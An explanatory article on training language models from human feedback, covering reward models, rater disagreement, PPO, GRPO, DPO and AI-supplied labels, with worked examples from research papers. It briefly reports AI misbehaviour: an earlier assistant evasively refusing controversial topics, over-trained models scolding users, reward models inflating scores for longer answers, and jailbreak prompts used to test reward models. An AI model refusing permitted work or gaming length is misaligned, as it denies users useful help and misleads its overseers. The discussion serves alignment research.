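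All three methods require someone to pick the numbers by hand. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object to this in *Beyond Binary Preferences* and instead learn the numbers from data using ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. Thresholds divide the range of possible score gaps into segments, one for each grade, and training adjusts the thresholds along with the scores. HelpSteer3's labels run from −3 to 3, so their seven grades need six thresholds, and a gap close to zero falls in the middle segment, which represents a tie.

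Afsharrad and colleagues tested this with three base models, two datasets and two benchmarks. Their best version beat the strongest of the three hand-set methods in 7 of the 12 combinations, so the gain in accuracy is modest. The size of the errors changed more. In one comparison, the plain Bradley-Terry model ranked 433 pairs wrongly, by an average of 3.8 points, while the ordinal model ranked 282 wrongly, by an average of 0.5. Smaller errors are less likely to mislead reinforcement learning. But Afsharrad and colleagues trained for eight passes through the data, which gives plain Bradley-Terry scores time to grow further apart, and their own loss includes a penalty that limits the thresholds. The difference in error size might be smaller after a single pass.

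Ouyang and colleagues split rankings into pairs for InstructGPT and divided each prompt's loss by its number of pairs, so a prompt with 36 pairs counted no more than one with 6. The Plackett-Luce model instead treats the whole ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all the answers, then the best of those left, and so on. If three answers score 2, 1 and 0, the first comes top with probability exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1) + exp(0)), or 67%. The second then beats the third with probability 73%, so the complete order has a probability of 49%. With only two answers, the formula is the same as Bradley and Terry's.

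### Scores from ratings of one answer

Some ratings concern a single answer, such as a thumbs-up from a user. For these, developers apply the sigmoid to the answer's score and treat the result as the probability of approval. The loss, called binary cross-entropy, is −ln σ(*r*) after a yes and −ln(1 − σ(*r*)) after a no. An answer with a score of 1 has a predicted approval rate of 73%, and the loss is again 0.31 after a yes or 1.31 after a no. The Bradley-Terry loss is the same loss applied to the difference between two scores.

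When users rate their satisfaction on a graded scale, developers can use ordinal regression, which places thresholds on the score to separate the grades. Suppose the four thresholds between one and five stars are −2, −1, 0.5 and 2, and an answer scores 1. The probability of four stars or fewer is σ(2 − 1), or 73%, and the probability of three or fewer is σ(0.5 − 1), or 38%. Subtracting gives a 35% chance of exactly four stars, and if the user gives four, the loss is about 1.04. With only two grades and one threshold at zero, this becomes the yes-or-no loss.

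The absolute values of these scores do matter. In the yes-or-no version, a score of 0 means an even chance of approval, so adding 100 to every score would ruin the predictions. Scores also become comparable across prompts. But a single rating depends on how hard the prompt was and how generous the rater is. Both effects largely cancel out in a comparison, because one person judges two answers to the same prompt.

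### What the score means when raters disagree

Raters often disagree because they want different things, which a model of random errors around one true score leaves out. Suppose 60% of raters value answer A one unit more than answer B, and the other 40% value B five units more than A. If each rater always picks the answer they value more, A wins 60% of the comparisons and the fitted score gap is ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41 in A's favour. But raters value B 1.4 units more on average, since 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4.

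If raters were less decisive, their votes would reveal slightly more about how strongly they prefer an answer. If each rater followed the Bradley-Terry formula with their own values, A would win only 44% of the comparisons, and the fitted gap would favour B by 0.24. Raising the minority's preference from five units to fifty would increase that gap only to 0.25, because the minority already picks B 99% of the time. More generally, Halpern and colleagues state that two populations can produce identical vote shares and still differ in the average value they place on the answers, unless the chance of picking an answer rises linearly with the difference in value.

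*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater was or which instructions they were following. In its hypothetical example, a chatbot for college applicants is trained on its customers' preferences. Most of the customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This slightly benefits the majority but deprives poorer students of information they may need to afford college.

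Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley-Terry scores rank answers by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons each answer wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and a network free to give each answer any score. At the best fit, the pushes described earlier cancel for each answer, so its average predicted win rate equals its average observed win rate. Predicted win rates rise with the score, so the answer with the highest observed average also has the highest score.

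This can put an answer first even when most raters prefer another. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Answer A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, an average of 60%. Answer B wins only 40% against A but 100% against C, an average of 70%. The reward model therefore scores B highest. Several apparently minor changes would put A first instead:

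- The developer leaves C out of the data.
- The developer replaces the votes on each pair with the majority verdict, which Halpern and colleagues describe as common practice.
- The 60% group misreports B as the worst answer, which cuts B's average to 40%.

The effect of C is a problem with language models because they often produce many near-copies of the same answer, and each extra copy of C would give B another easy win. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that are similar to many others, but the developer still has to decide how to measure similarity.

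Preferences can also be circular. For example, one third of raters might rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the last third C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences, and the best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), one person's preferences can also be circular when different qualities decide different comparisons. Nash learning from human feedback avoids the problem by working with the pairwise preferences directly. It looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In this example, that policy would give each answer a third of the time.

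### Alternatives to one score for everyone

A reward model can predict a spread of scores for each answer, which is wider when raters disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues built one version that predicts a mean and variance for each answer and another that predicts a probability for each of several score levels. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley-Terry model is a special case of this approach under certain assumptions about the spread.

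Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harm labels. For models trained on both kinds, the data didn't indicate which labels were which. The researchers used jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and measured how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
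|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harm labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both kinds of label | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Score levels, judged by the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Score levels, judged by the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row uses the score at the bottom 1% of each answer's spread, so an answer scores low if it looks very bad by either standard. This caution produced the improvement, since the same model did worse than the ordinary one when its average score was used instead. The figures measure how reward models rank answers, which is weaker evidence than how a chatbot trained on those rankings behaves.

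Developers can also score an answer on several qualities and combine the scores. *VRM* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that estimates from the prompt how much each quality should count, so that safety can count more when a prompt invites harm. To train these weights, the researchers use GPT-4's ratings of each quality and give more weight to the qualities on which the preferred answer scored well. This inference is questionable, because the preferred answer may be very polite even if politeness isn't why it was preferred.

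Other models account for differences between raters. The simplest multiply the score gap by a reliability number for each person. With a gap of 1, a rater with a reliability of 2 picks the better answer 88% of the time, and a rater with a reliability of 0.2 picks it 55% of the time. Fitting these numbers reduces the influence of inconsistent raters. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes several versions. The method handles careless raters better than careful raters with unusual values, who can also get low reliability numbers because they consistently disagree with the majority. The model then treats their real preferences as noise.

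Personalised reward models do not assume that all raters share one score. In one design described by Liu, Shi and Sun, information about the rater changes the weight of each feature of an answer. Other designs sort raters into groups and fit a reward model for each group. Developers need to know at least which labels came from the same person. If each rater makes one anonymous comparison and the votes split evenly, developers cannot tell whether the raters are all indifferent or belong to two camps with strong opposing views. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports that identifying hidden types of rater requires rankings of three or more answers. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that two comparisons per person can be enough, but only under extra assumptions about how preferences are structured.

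A reward model can also learn a person's taste from examples. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) give the model a few preference pairs along with the answers to score, and it adjusts its scores to match the examples without further training. With more examples, its accuracy on RM-Bench, a public test for reward models, rose from 60.5% to 70.8%. The model also outputs a measure of confidence. A penalty in the loss prevents the runaway gaps described earlier. At one setting of the penalty, the ideal prediction for a training pair is 67% with one example and 94% with sixteen.

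### The case for keeping a single score

A single score works well where raters largely agree, as they do on many tasks. For instance, the reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted the choices of new labellers almost as well as those of the labellers whose data they were trained on. Personalisation needs data about each user, and most users supply very little. Halpern and colleagues also mention the concern that personalisation could narrow what people read and reinforce their existing views.

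One advantage of the Borda count is that it tends to favour answers that nearly everyone finds acceptable over answers that one group loves and another hates, although critics say this rewards blandness. Maximising average value would give more influence to the people who feel most strongly. This would help the students in the Pell Grant example, but Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that it could be dangerous when those people have extreme preferences.

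If a developer releases one model to everybody, training separate reward models for different groups only postpones the decision about how to combine their conflicting preferences. But it lets the developer choose how much each group's preferences count, which with a single reward model depends on the make-up of the labelling team.

### What the labels must cover, and which errors matter

A comparison provides information only about the features on which two answers differ. If the chosen answer is always both longer and more accurate, adding more such pairs cannot separate the effect of length from that of accuracy. Answers also need to be linked by a chain of comparisons. If each answer had its own separate score, comparing A with B and C with D would provide no information about how A ranks against C. A neural network fills such gaps by generalising from other answers, and it may do so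 wrongly.

A label adds little information when one answer is much more likely to win. The information is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the predicted probability that the first answer wins. This is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair and about 0.0066 for a pair whose scores differ by 5. If the answers in both pairs differ by the same amount in their features, about 38 labels on the uneven pair provide as much information as one label on the even pair.

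Good coverage doesn't guarantee a sensible fit, because the scores of different answers depend on the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem about reward models in which training changes only the final layer. In some cases, every rater prefers one answer to another, but the fitted model scores the preferred answer lower because getting this pair wrong lets the model fit the rest of the data better. The theorem shows that such cases exist but not how often they occur in practice.

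Random labelling errors are easier to tolerate. If a fifth of the labels flip at random, a 73% preference appears as 64%, and the fitted score gap shrinks from 1 to 0.57. The better answer still has the higher score, and more labels make its lead more certain. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that, under mild conditions, the fitted scores rank answers by their average value if raters' deviations from that average are independent and follow the same pattern for every answer. In experiments by Afsharrad and colleagues, benchmark results stayed about the same when a quarter of the labels were replaced with random ones, and the models still learned something useful when half were replaced.

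The noise is sometimes uneven. When most raters overlook a large difference in quality between two answers, the fitted scores are as close as they would be for two equally good answers.

Systematic errors are worse, because they don't average out. Suppose raters overvalue a confident tone by one unit, and a confident answer is actually half a unit worse than a cautious one. The confident answer will then appear half a unit better in the labels, and collecting more labels will only measure that false lead more precisely. Some systematic errors do little harm, however. When Afsharrad and colleagues moved every label by one grade, their models' average accuracy on one benchmark stayed between 81% and 85%, compared with 84% for the original labels. The learned thresholds could correct for this error because it was unrelated to what the answers said. They can't correct for a preference for confident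 prose, because that preference depends on the answer's text and the network learns it as part of the score.

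## How does the score change the language model?

Reinforcement learning raises the policy's average score but penalizes it for moving away from a reference model, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. Without that penalty, the best policy would give only the highest-scoring answer to each prompt.

### The objective and its solution

Let π(*y*) be the probability that the policy gives answer *y* to a prompt, and π₀(*y*) the probability that the reference model gives it. Training looks for the policy that maximises

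average score − β × KL divergence.

The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) over the answers the policy writes. It is zero when the policy matches the reference model, and it grows as the policy favours answers that the reference model rarely gives. The developer chooses β, which sets how strongly training penalises this divergence.

For any one prompt, the best policy is

π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / Z.

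The formula multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(*r*/β), then divides by Z, the sum of all these products, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

Moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the best possible policy, so under that policy, a little more probability must be worth the same on every answer. Apart from a constant, that worth is *r*(*y*) − β ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)). Setting it to the same value for every answer and solving for π gives the formula. Lambert derives the same formula by rewriting the objective as a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and π\*, which is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise.

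Take a prompt with three possible answers:

| Answer | Score | Old probability | New probability, β = 1 | New probability, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| C | 2 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

With β = 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. The products are 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, and dividing each by their sum, 2.79, gives the fourth column. The average score rises from 0.70 to 1.35 and the KL divergence is 0.32, so the objective is 1.03. A policy that always gave answer C would score 2, but its KL divergence of 1.61 would reduce the objective to 0.39, below the 0.70 for the unchanged policy.

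Halving β has the same effect as doubling every score, so the size of the gaps between scores matters. In the Bradley-Terry model, exp(gap) is the odds that a rater prefers one answer to the other. With β = 1, training multiplies the policy's odds between two answers by the raters' odds. If the policy was equally likely to give the panicking presenter the warm answer or the blunt one before training, and 73% of raters prefer the warm one, training makes the warm answer 2.7 times as likely as the blunt one. With β = 0.1, the warm answer becomes about 22,000 times as likely, so the policy almost never gives the blunt one, even though 27% of raters prefer it.

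Nobody can apply the formula directly, because Z is a sum over every possible answer. Developers approximate the solution by sampling answers and adjusting the network a little at a time.

### One training step

InstructGPT's developers used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the dominant method in early large-scale RLHF. In each step, the policy answers a batch of prompts, and the program records the probability of each token the policy picked. The reward model then scores each finished answer, and the program subtracts a KL penalty, β ln(π/π₀), at each token, so the penalty applies where the policy departed from the reference model. Reward models give unpredictable scores to answers cut off by the length limit, so Lambert recommends a fixed penalty for those answers.

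The program next compares the reward with a baseline. PPO trains a second network, the value network, to supply this baseline by predicting the final reward from the text so far. In Lambert's illustration, the answer's reward is 0.73, and the value network's prediction rises from 0.45 at the first token to 0.73 at the last. A token's advantage is the reward minus the prediction at that point, so the advantage is 0.28 at the first token and 0 at the last.

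Finally, the program adjusts the policy to make tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. Let ρ be a token's new probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer, and *A* its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A*),

where "clip" holds ρ within the stated range. Suppose that ε is 0.2 and a token had probability 0.10. If its advantage is positive, the push on it stops once its probability passes 0.12. If its advantage is negative, the push stops below 0.08. The limit matters because the program usually makes between one and four adjustments on a batch before sampling again, and the old samples become a poorer guide as the policy moves.

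GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, does without the value network and so saves the memory that another copy of the model would take. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and their average score serves as the baseline:

*A* = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Four answers with scores of 0, 1, 1 and 2 have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. Clipping works as in PPO, but GRPO normally puts the KL penalty in the loss rather than in the reward. According to Lambert, many developers now drop the penalty when training with verifiable rewards.

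Dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate small differences between scores. Two answers with scores of 1.00 and 1.01 get advantages of −1 and 1, the same as two answers with scores of 0 and 10. A difference that is probably noise then changes the policy as much as a large one. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, but Lambert points out that this gives less weight to hard problems on which only one or two answers succeed, and those may be the most instructive.

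### Choosing the best of several answers

Best-of-N uses the reward model without changing the policy. The policy generates N answers, and the user sees the one with the highest score. In the three-answer example with N = 4, the user sees answer C 59% of the time, B 35% and A 6%. Only the order of the scores matters, so C would be chosen just as often if it scored 200. The policy must generate N answers for every request, although Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques.

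Developers can do that extra computation once, during training, with a method called rejection sampling. The policy writes perhaps 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best, and supervised fine-tuning trains the policy to imitate them. Developers discard the other answers, so the policy never learns what to avoid. Lambert calls this one of the most widely used and least documented methods in the field.

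Developers can train the policy on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt or on the highest-scoring answers overall. In Lambert's example of five prompts with four answers each, the five highest-scoring answers overall include two to the third prompt and none to the fifth. Choosing the best answers overall is hard to justify with a Bradley-Terry reward model, because its scores aren't comparable across prompts. As a control, Lambert suggests training another copy of the policy on randomly chosen answers. If the policy trained on the selected answers does no better than this copy, the reward model isn't helping.

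### DPO: training on the pairs directly

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the solution above and rearranged it to give the score in terms of the policy:

*r*(*y*) = β ln(π\*(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) + β ln Z.

Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one score from the other. The sum that nobody could compute is no longer needed. Putting the policy in training in place of π\* gives

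loss = −ln σ(β ln(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − β ln(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))).

This is the reward model's loss from the previous section, with the policy's change in probability as the score. The policy starts out equal to the reference model, so the gap between the two answers' scores is initially 0 and the loss is 0.69. Each update raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected one's, and pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly get larger updates. The developer needs only preference pairs and the reference model, without sampling or a value network.

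With β = 0.1, a score gap of 1 requires the two log-ratios to differ by 10. This difference is spread over all the tokens in both answers, so if each answer has 100 tokens, the chosen answer's tokens need to become only about 5% more likely on average and the rejected answer's about 5% less.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so training can lower the probabilities of both. According to Lambert, this often happens, with the rejected answer's probability falling further. The lost probability must go to answers that nobody rated. It isn't well known how much harm this does in practice, but Lambert offers this as one reason why methods that sample fresh answers can do better.

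### Fresh answers and fresh ratings

Laboratories alternate between collecting ratings and training so that the reward model stays accurate as the language model changes. Meta, for example, collected labels for Llama 2 in successive rounds and trained Llama 2 with both rejection sampling and PPO.

Such a round adds both new answers from the policy and new ratings. A Meta experiment shows how much the new answers contribute by themselves, because it added no new human ratings during training. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO and varied how often they updated the copy of the policy that wrote the training answers. The original model wrote all the answers in the offline version, while the current policy wrote them at every step in the online version. For chat prompts, a fixed reward model picked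 the best and worst answers to form each pair. For mathematics, a program checked the final answer.

| Training | Maths accuracy (Math500) | Chat win rate (AlpacaEval) | Chat score (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 47.4% | 32.0% | 27.8 |
| DPO, offline | 53.7% | 39.4% | 38.2 |
| DPO, new copy every 10 steps | 57.2% | 61.1% | 43.0 |
| DPO, online | 58.7% | 62.8% | 50.4 |
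| GRPO, online | 58.1% | 59.1% | 54.3 |

GPT-4o judged the chat answers. Fresh answers made a large difference, but the choice between DPO and GRPO made little. In mathematics, updating the answer-writing copy of the model every 100 steps worked as well as updating it at every step, though the same interval made chat training unstable. Less frequent updates make it easier for many machines to write answers in parallel while training continues. Some of the chat gains may have come from the reward model scoring longer answers higher, since answers grew longer during training. To limit this, Lanchantin and colleagues used a length-adjusted reward to choose which checkpoint to keep, and AlpacaEval's win rate also corrects for length.

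Current practice varies more than these results might suggest. Tülu 3's preference pairs mixed answers from the model in training with answers from other models. Two open models released in 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, used pairs in which a large Qwen model wrote the chosen answer and a very small one wrote the rejected answer. Lambert describes the theory behind this, delta learning, as the idea that the difference in quality within a pair matters more than which models wrote the answers. A developer can prepare such pairs once instead of in rounds.

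### DPO or an explicit reward model?

The first comparisons, by Rafailov and colleagues on models of up to 6 billion parameters, favoured DPO. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to the human-written reference about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO, and human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference and PPO won 26%. The evidence on dialogue was weaker because the public PPO model did no better than its base model. The researchers used best-of-128 as a stand-in for PPO, and DPO roughly matched it.

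PPO is difficult to set up well, and a poorly tuned PPO baseline makes DPO look better by comparison. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) found that PPO beat DPO in every experiment when it used large batches, normalised advantages and a reference model that slowly followed the policy. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the methods on five datasets, using the same 13-billion-parameter starting model and the same preference pairs for both. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average. It did better by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but worse by 2.5 in truthfulness. The choice of data mattered far more. Across the 14 datasets that Ivison and colleagues tried with DPO, average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0.

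These comparisons mix two differences, since PPO uses both a separate reward model and fresh answers. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, tried to isolate the reward model's contribution. They used one large reward model in place of human judgement to label all the pairs. One policy trained on those pairs with ordinary DPO. Another trained with three rounds of DPO, in which a separate preference model, trained on the same pairs, picked the best and worst of the policy's new answers. A third trained on the original pairs only, but with the preference model's predicted probabilities blended into the labels. The table gives each policy's win rate, averaged over two sets of comparison answers.

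| Labels flipped at random | Ordinary DPO | Three rounds with a preference model | DPO with predicted probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 73% | 68% |
| 30% | 49% | 54% | 60% |
| 45% | 38% | 11% | 40% |

The preference model had no training data that ordinary DPO lacked, so extra data cannot explain its advantage. When Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on randomly flipped labels, the policy, used as its own reward model, could memorise them completely, while the separate preference model stayed at chance. The preference model must reduce each answer to one number from a single final layer, which apparently gives it less freedom to fit noise. It also judged new answers more accurately. The third column of win rates suggests that a good part of the benefit comes from this better judgement, because the policy in that column was not trained on any fresh answers.

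In the bottom row, 45% of labels are flipped, so a true 73% preference appears as 52% and the preference model learns very little. The rounds then train the policy on the preference model's mistakes, because the answers it picks as winners are the ones it most overrates. Label noise hurt ordinary DPO less because its pairs came from the original data. The rounds also took 2.67 hours, compared with 0.92 for ordinary DPO. These results come from small models and simulated raters that follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, which real raters don't.

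Theoretical results show a similar trade-off. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) found that training on an explicit reward model does better when the reward model can represent the true preferences but the policy is too limited to reach the ideal solution, and that DPO does better when the reward model is the limited one. Liu, Shi and Sun add that explicit reward models can make better use of scarce data. Lambert writes that DPO usually performs slightly worse but remains common because it is simple and lets developers try new data quickly.

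### Combining several rewards

Developers usually want several qualities in a policy's answers, such as helpfulness, safety and correctness. The most direct way to combine them is a weighted sum of their scores, for example 0.5 × helpfulness + 0.5 × safety. In the solution above, each signal then changes the policy's odds between two answers by a factor of exp(weight × gap / β), where the gap is the difference between the answers' scores on that signal.

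A signal's influence depends on its weight and on how much its scores differ between answers. Suppose that two answers differ by 4 in helpfulness score and by 0.1 in safety score. If each signal has a weight of 0.5, helpfulness contributes 2 to the difference in total reward and safety contributes 0.05. Rescaling both signals to the same spread helps at first, but the spread changes during training. Once nearly all the answers are safe, their safety scores barely differ, so the safety signal has little influence whatever its weight. Signals can also overlap. If two reward models both favour long answers, the total reward counts length twice.

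Another method uses each reward on its own set of prompts. Lanchantin and colleagues used the mathematics checker on mathematics problems and the reward model on chat prompts, and compared training on one set with training on both.

| Training prompts | Maths accuracy (Math500) | Chat win rate (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| Maths only | 58.7% | 36.2% |
| Chat only | 35.0% | 62.8% |
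| Both, mixed in every batch | 57.3% | 65.6% |
| Chat first, then maths | 54.7% | 71.9% |
| Maths first, then chat | 33.3% | 78.8% |

Training on chat alone made the model worse at mathematics than it was at the start. Mixing chat and mathematics prompts kept nearly all of the gains in both. Training on chat last produced the best chat result in the table but undid the earlier progress in mathematics.

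The proportions in the mixture were misleading in the same way as weights. The researchers supplied twice as many mathematics prompts as chat prompts because they had to skip about half of the mathematics ones. If the sampled answers to a problem are all right or all wrong, there is no pair of right and wrong answers to learn from. GRPO can't learn from such a group either, because every advantage in it is zero.

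With a weighted sum, a large enough gain in helpfulness can outweigh any amount of harm. The developer can instead use a constraint, setting a limit on average harm and maximising helpfulness within it. In practice, the program puts a weight on harm, raising it while the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it when the policy is well within the limit. *Safe RLHF*, which asked labellers about helpfulness and safety separately, trained its models this way. Early PPO programs similarly adjusted β, the weight on the KL penalty, to hold the divergence near a target, although Lambert reports that most now keep β fixed. With a constraint, the developer doesn't have to guess the right weight, but a few answers can still do serious harm while the average stays under the limit.

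## Can a language model supply the ratings instead of people?

A language model can compare two answers much as a human labeller does, and developers can train a reward model on its choices with the same loss they use for human labels. On tasks such as summarising a short post, people like the resulting policies about as much as policies trained on human labels. Model labels are less reliable when the choice depends on which answer is correct, and they have biases that developers need to measure against human judgements.

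### From two answers to a label

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical procedure. The labelling model receives instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, and then the user's text with two answers numbered 1 and 2. The input ends with "Preferred Response=". The program takes the probabilities that the model assigns to "1" and "2" as the next token and rescales them to add up to 1.

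The order of the answers can affect the result, so the program asks again with the answers swapped and averages the two results. If the labelling model gives the panicking presenter's warm answer 80% when it comes first and 60% when it comes second, the label is 70%. The reward model then trains on that label as if 70 of 100 raters had chosen the warm answer. But the 70% measures how strongly one model favours an answer, which may differ from the share of people who would choose it.

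Lee and colleagues tested several ways of wording the request, using Google's PaLM 2 Large as the labeller. On summaries, a bare question produced 76.1% agreement with human labels. Giving the model detailed instructions and having it write out its reasoning before the verdict raised this to 78.0%. Worked examples helped the model judge which reply was less harmful, but they didn't help on summaries, where adding eight to the detailed instructions cut agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%. People labelling the same dataset agreed with one another 73–77% of the time, but the model's 78.0% isn't quite comparable, because Lee and colleagues tested it only on pairs where the human labeller had been confident.

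### Constitutional AI

RLAIF began at Anthropic as an attempt to make an assistant less evasive. The company's earlier model often refused to discuss controversial subjects because labellers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted a model that would decline harmful requests and explain why. They wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution, and a few worked examples, rather than collecting human labels for harm.

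In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful corrected its own answers. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. When asked what is harmful about this answer, the model writes that hacking the wifi invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. When asked for a revision, it advises against hacking. The model repeated the critique and revision four times for each of 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, with a principle picked at random each time. People wrote 42,496 of the prompts, and a language model wrote the rest. Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful. For large models, skipping the critique made little difference.

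The second stage produced the ratings. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a separate labelling model read them as options A and B, together with one principle chosen at random. One principle was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probabilities this model gave A and B became the label. Bai and colleagues trained a single reward model on these 182,831 comparisons, which replaced people's judgements of harm, and on 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

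Using the labelling model's probabilities as labels worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, it usually settled on one option, so its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Policies trained on those labels gave more extreme answers. Bai and colleagues therefore limited the labels to between 40% and 60%. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 60% label corresponds to a score gap of only 0.41, so no single label could push two scores far apart.

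Crowdworkers then talked to pairs of finished models and chose between their replies. At a given level of helpfulness, they judged the constitutional models less harmful than the models trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The constitutional models were also almost never evasive.

This is good evidence that the method works, but it doesn't show that a model judges harm better than people do. The crowdworkers in the final test were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. The labellers whose data trained the rival model were not, so the rival was trained for a different goal from the one the test measured. The constitutional models also started reinforcement learning from a model already trained on the revised answers, while the rival started from a pretrained model. With too much training, the constitutional models scolded users or added stock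 phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

### The same pairs, labelled by people and by a model

Lee and colleagues designed a more direct comparison. They had PaLM 2 Large label pairs of answers that people had already labelled, and trained one reward model on each set of labels. They then used each reward model to train a copy of the same small policy, PaLM 2 Extra-Small. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue, the last two using Anthropic's data. Human evaluators ranked the results without knowing their source. The table shows how often they preferred the first policy, with figures corrected for answer length in brackets. "Baseline" means the policy before reinforcement learning.

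| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF against baseline | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
| RLHF against baseline | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
| RLAIF against RLHF | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |
| RLAIF with a small labeller against baseline | 68% (59%) | Not tested |
| Labeller used directly as reward, against baseline | 74% (65%) | 66% |

On the harmless dialogue task, evaluators rated each answer separately and judged 64% of the baseline's answers harmless, compared with 76% of RLHF's and 88% of RLAIF's. Low-quality human labels may explain part of the gap between RLHF and RLAIF, since Anthropic's researchers had often disagreed with their own labellers.

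In the fourth row of the table, the labeller was the same size as the policy. This labeller, PaLM 2 Extra-Small, agreed with people on only 62.7% of summaries, compared with 78.0% for the large version. Yet the policy trained on its labels did nearly as well as the one trained on the large labeller's, and the difference was not statistically significant. Training a reward model on many noisy labels apparently averaged out some of the errors.

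For the last row, Lee and colleagues dropped the reward model. During training, PaLM 2 Extra-Small rated each new answer from 1 to 10, and the reward was the average rating, weighted by the probability the model gave each number. If the model splits its probability evenly between 7 and 8, the answer scores 7.5. Evaluators preferred this policy's summaries 60% of the time over those from a policy trained with a reward model based on the same labeller's judgements. Lee and colleagues suggest that the separate reward model lost some of the labeller's judgement and became outdated as the policy changed. In the dialogue version, the labeller and the starting policy were exactly the same model, so the policy improved using only ratings from its own starting version.

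All three tasks suit a model rater. A labeller can check a summary against the post provided, and can usually recognise a rude or dangerous reply without specialist knowledge. The experiments included no mathematics, programming or expert questions. Evaluators also judged helpfulness by choosing the answer they preferred, which is a weak test of whether it was true.

### Where agreement breaks down

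Li, Xiao and colleagues at Tencent (*HRLAIF*, 2024) found a problem that those tasks could have missed. They used GPT-3.5 to label answers to 18,500 Chinese and English prompts, then had people check 500 pairs from each main category. They left out ties, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Type of prompt | Agreement with people | With checks against known answers |
|---|---|---|
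| Open question answering | 78% | 78% (no check added) |
| Mathematics | 56% | 80% |
| Multiple choice | 48% | 82% |
| Reasoning, reading comprehension and summaries | 57% | 57% (no check added) |

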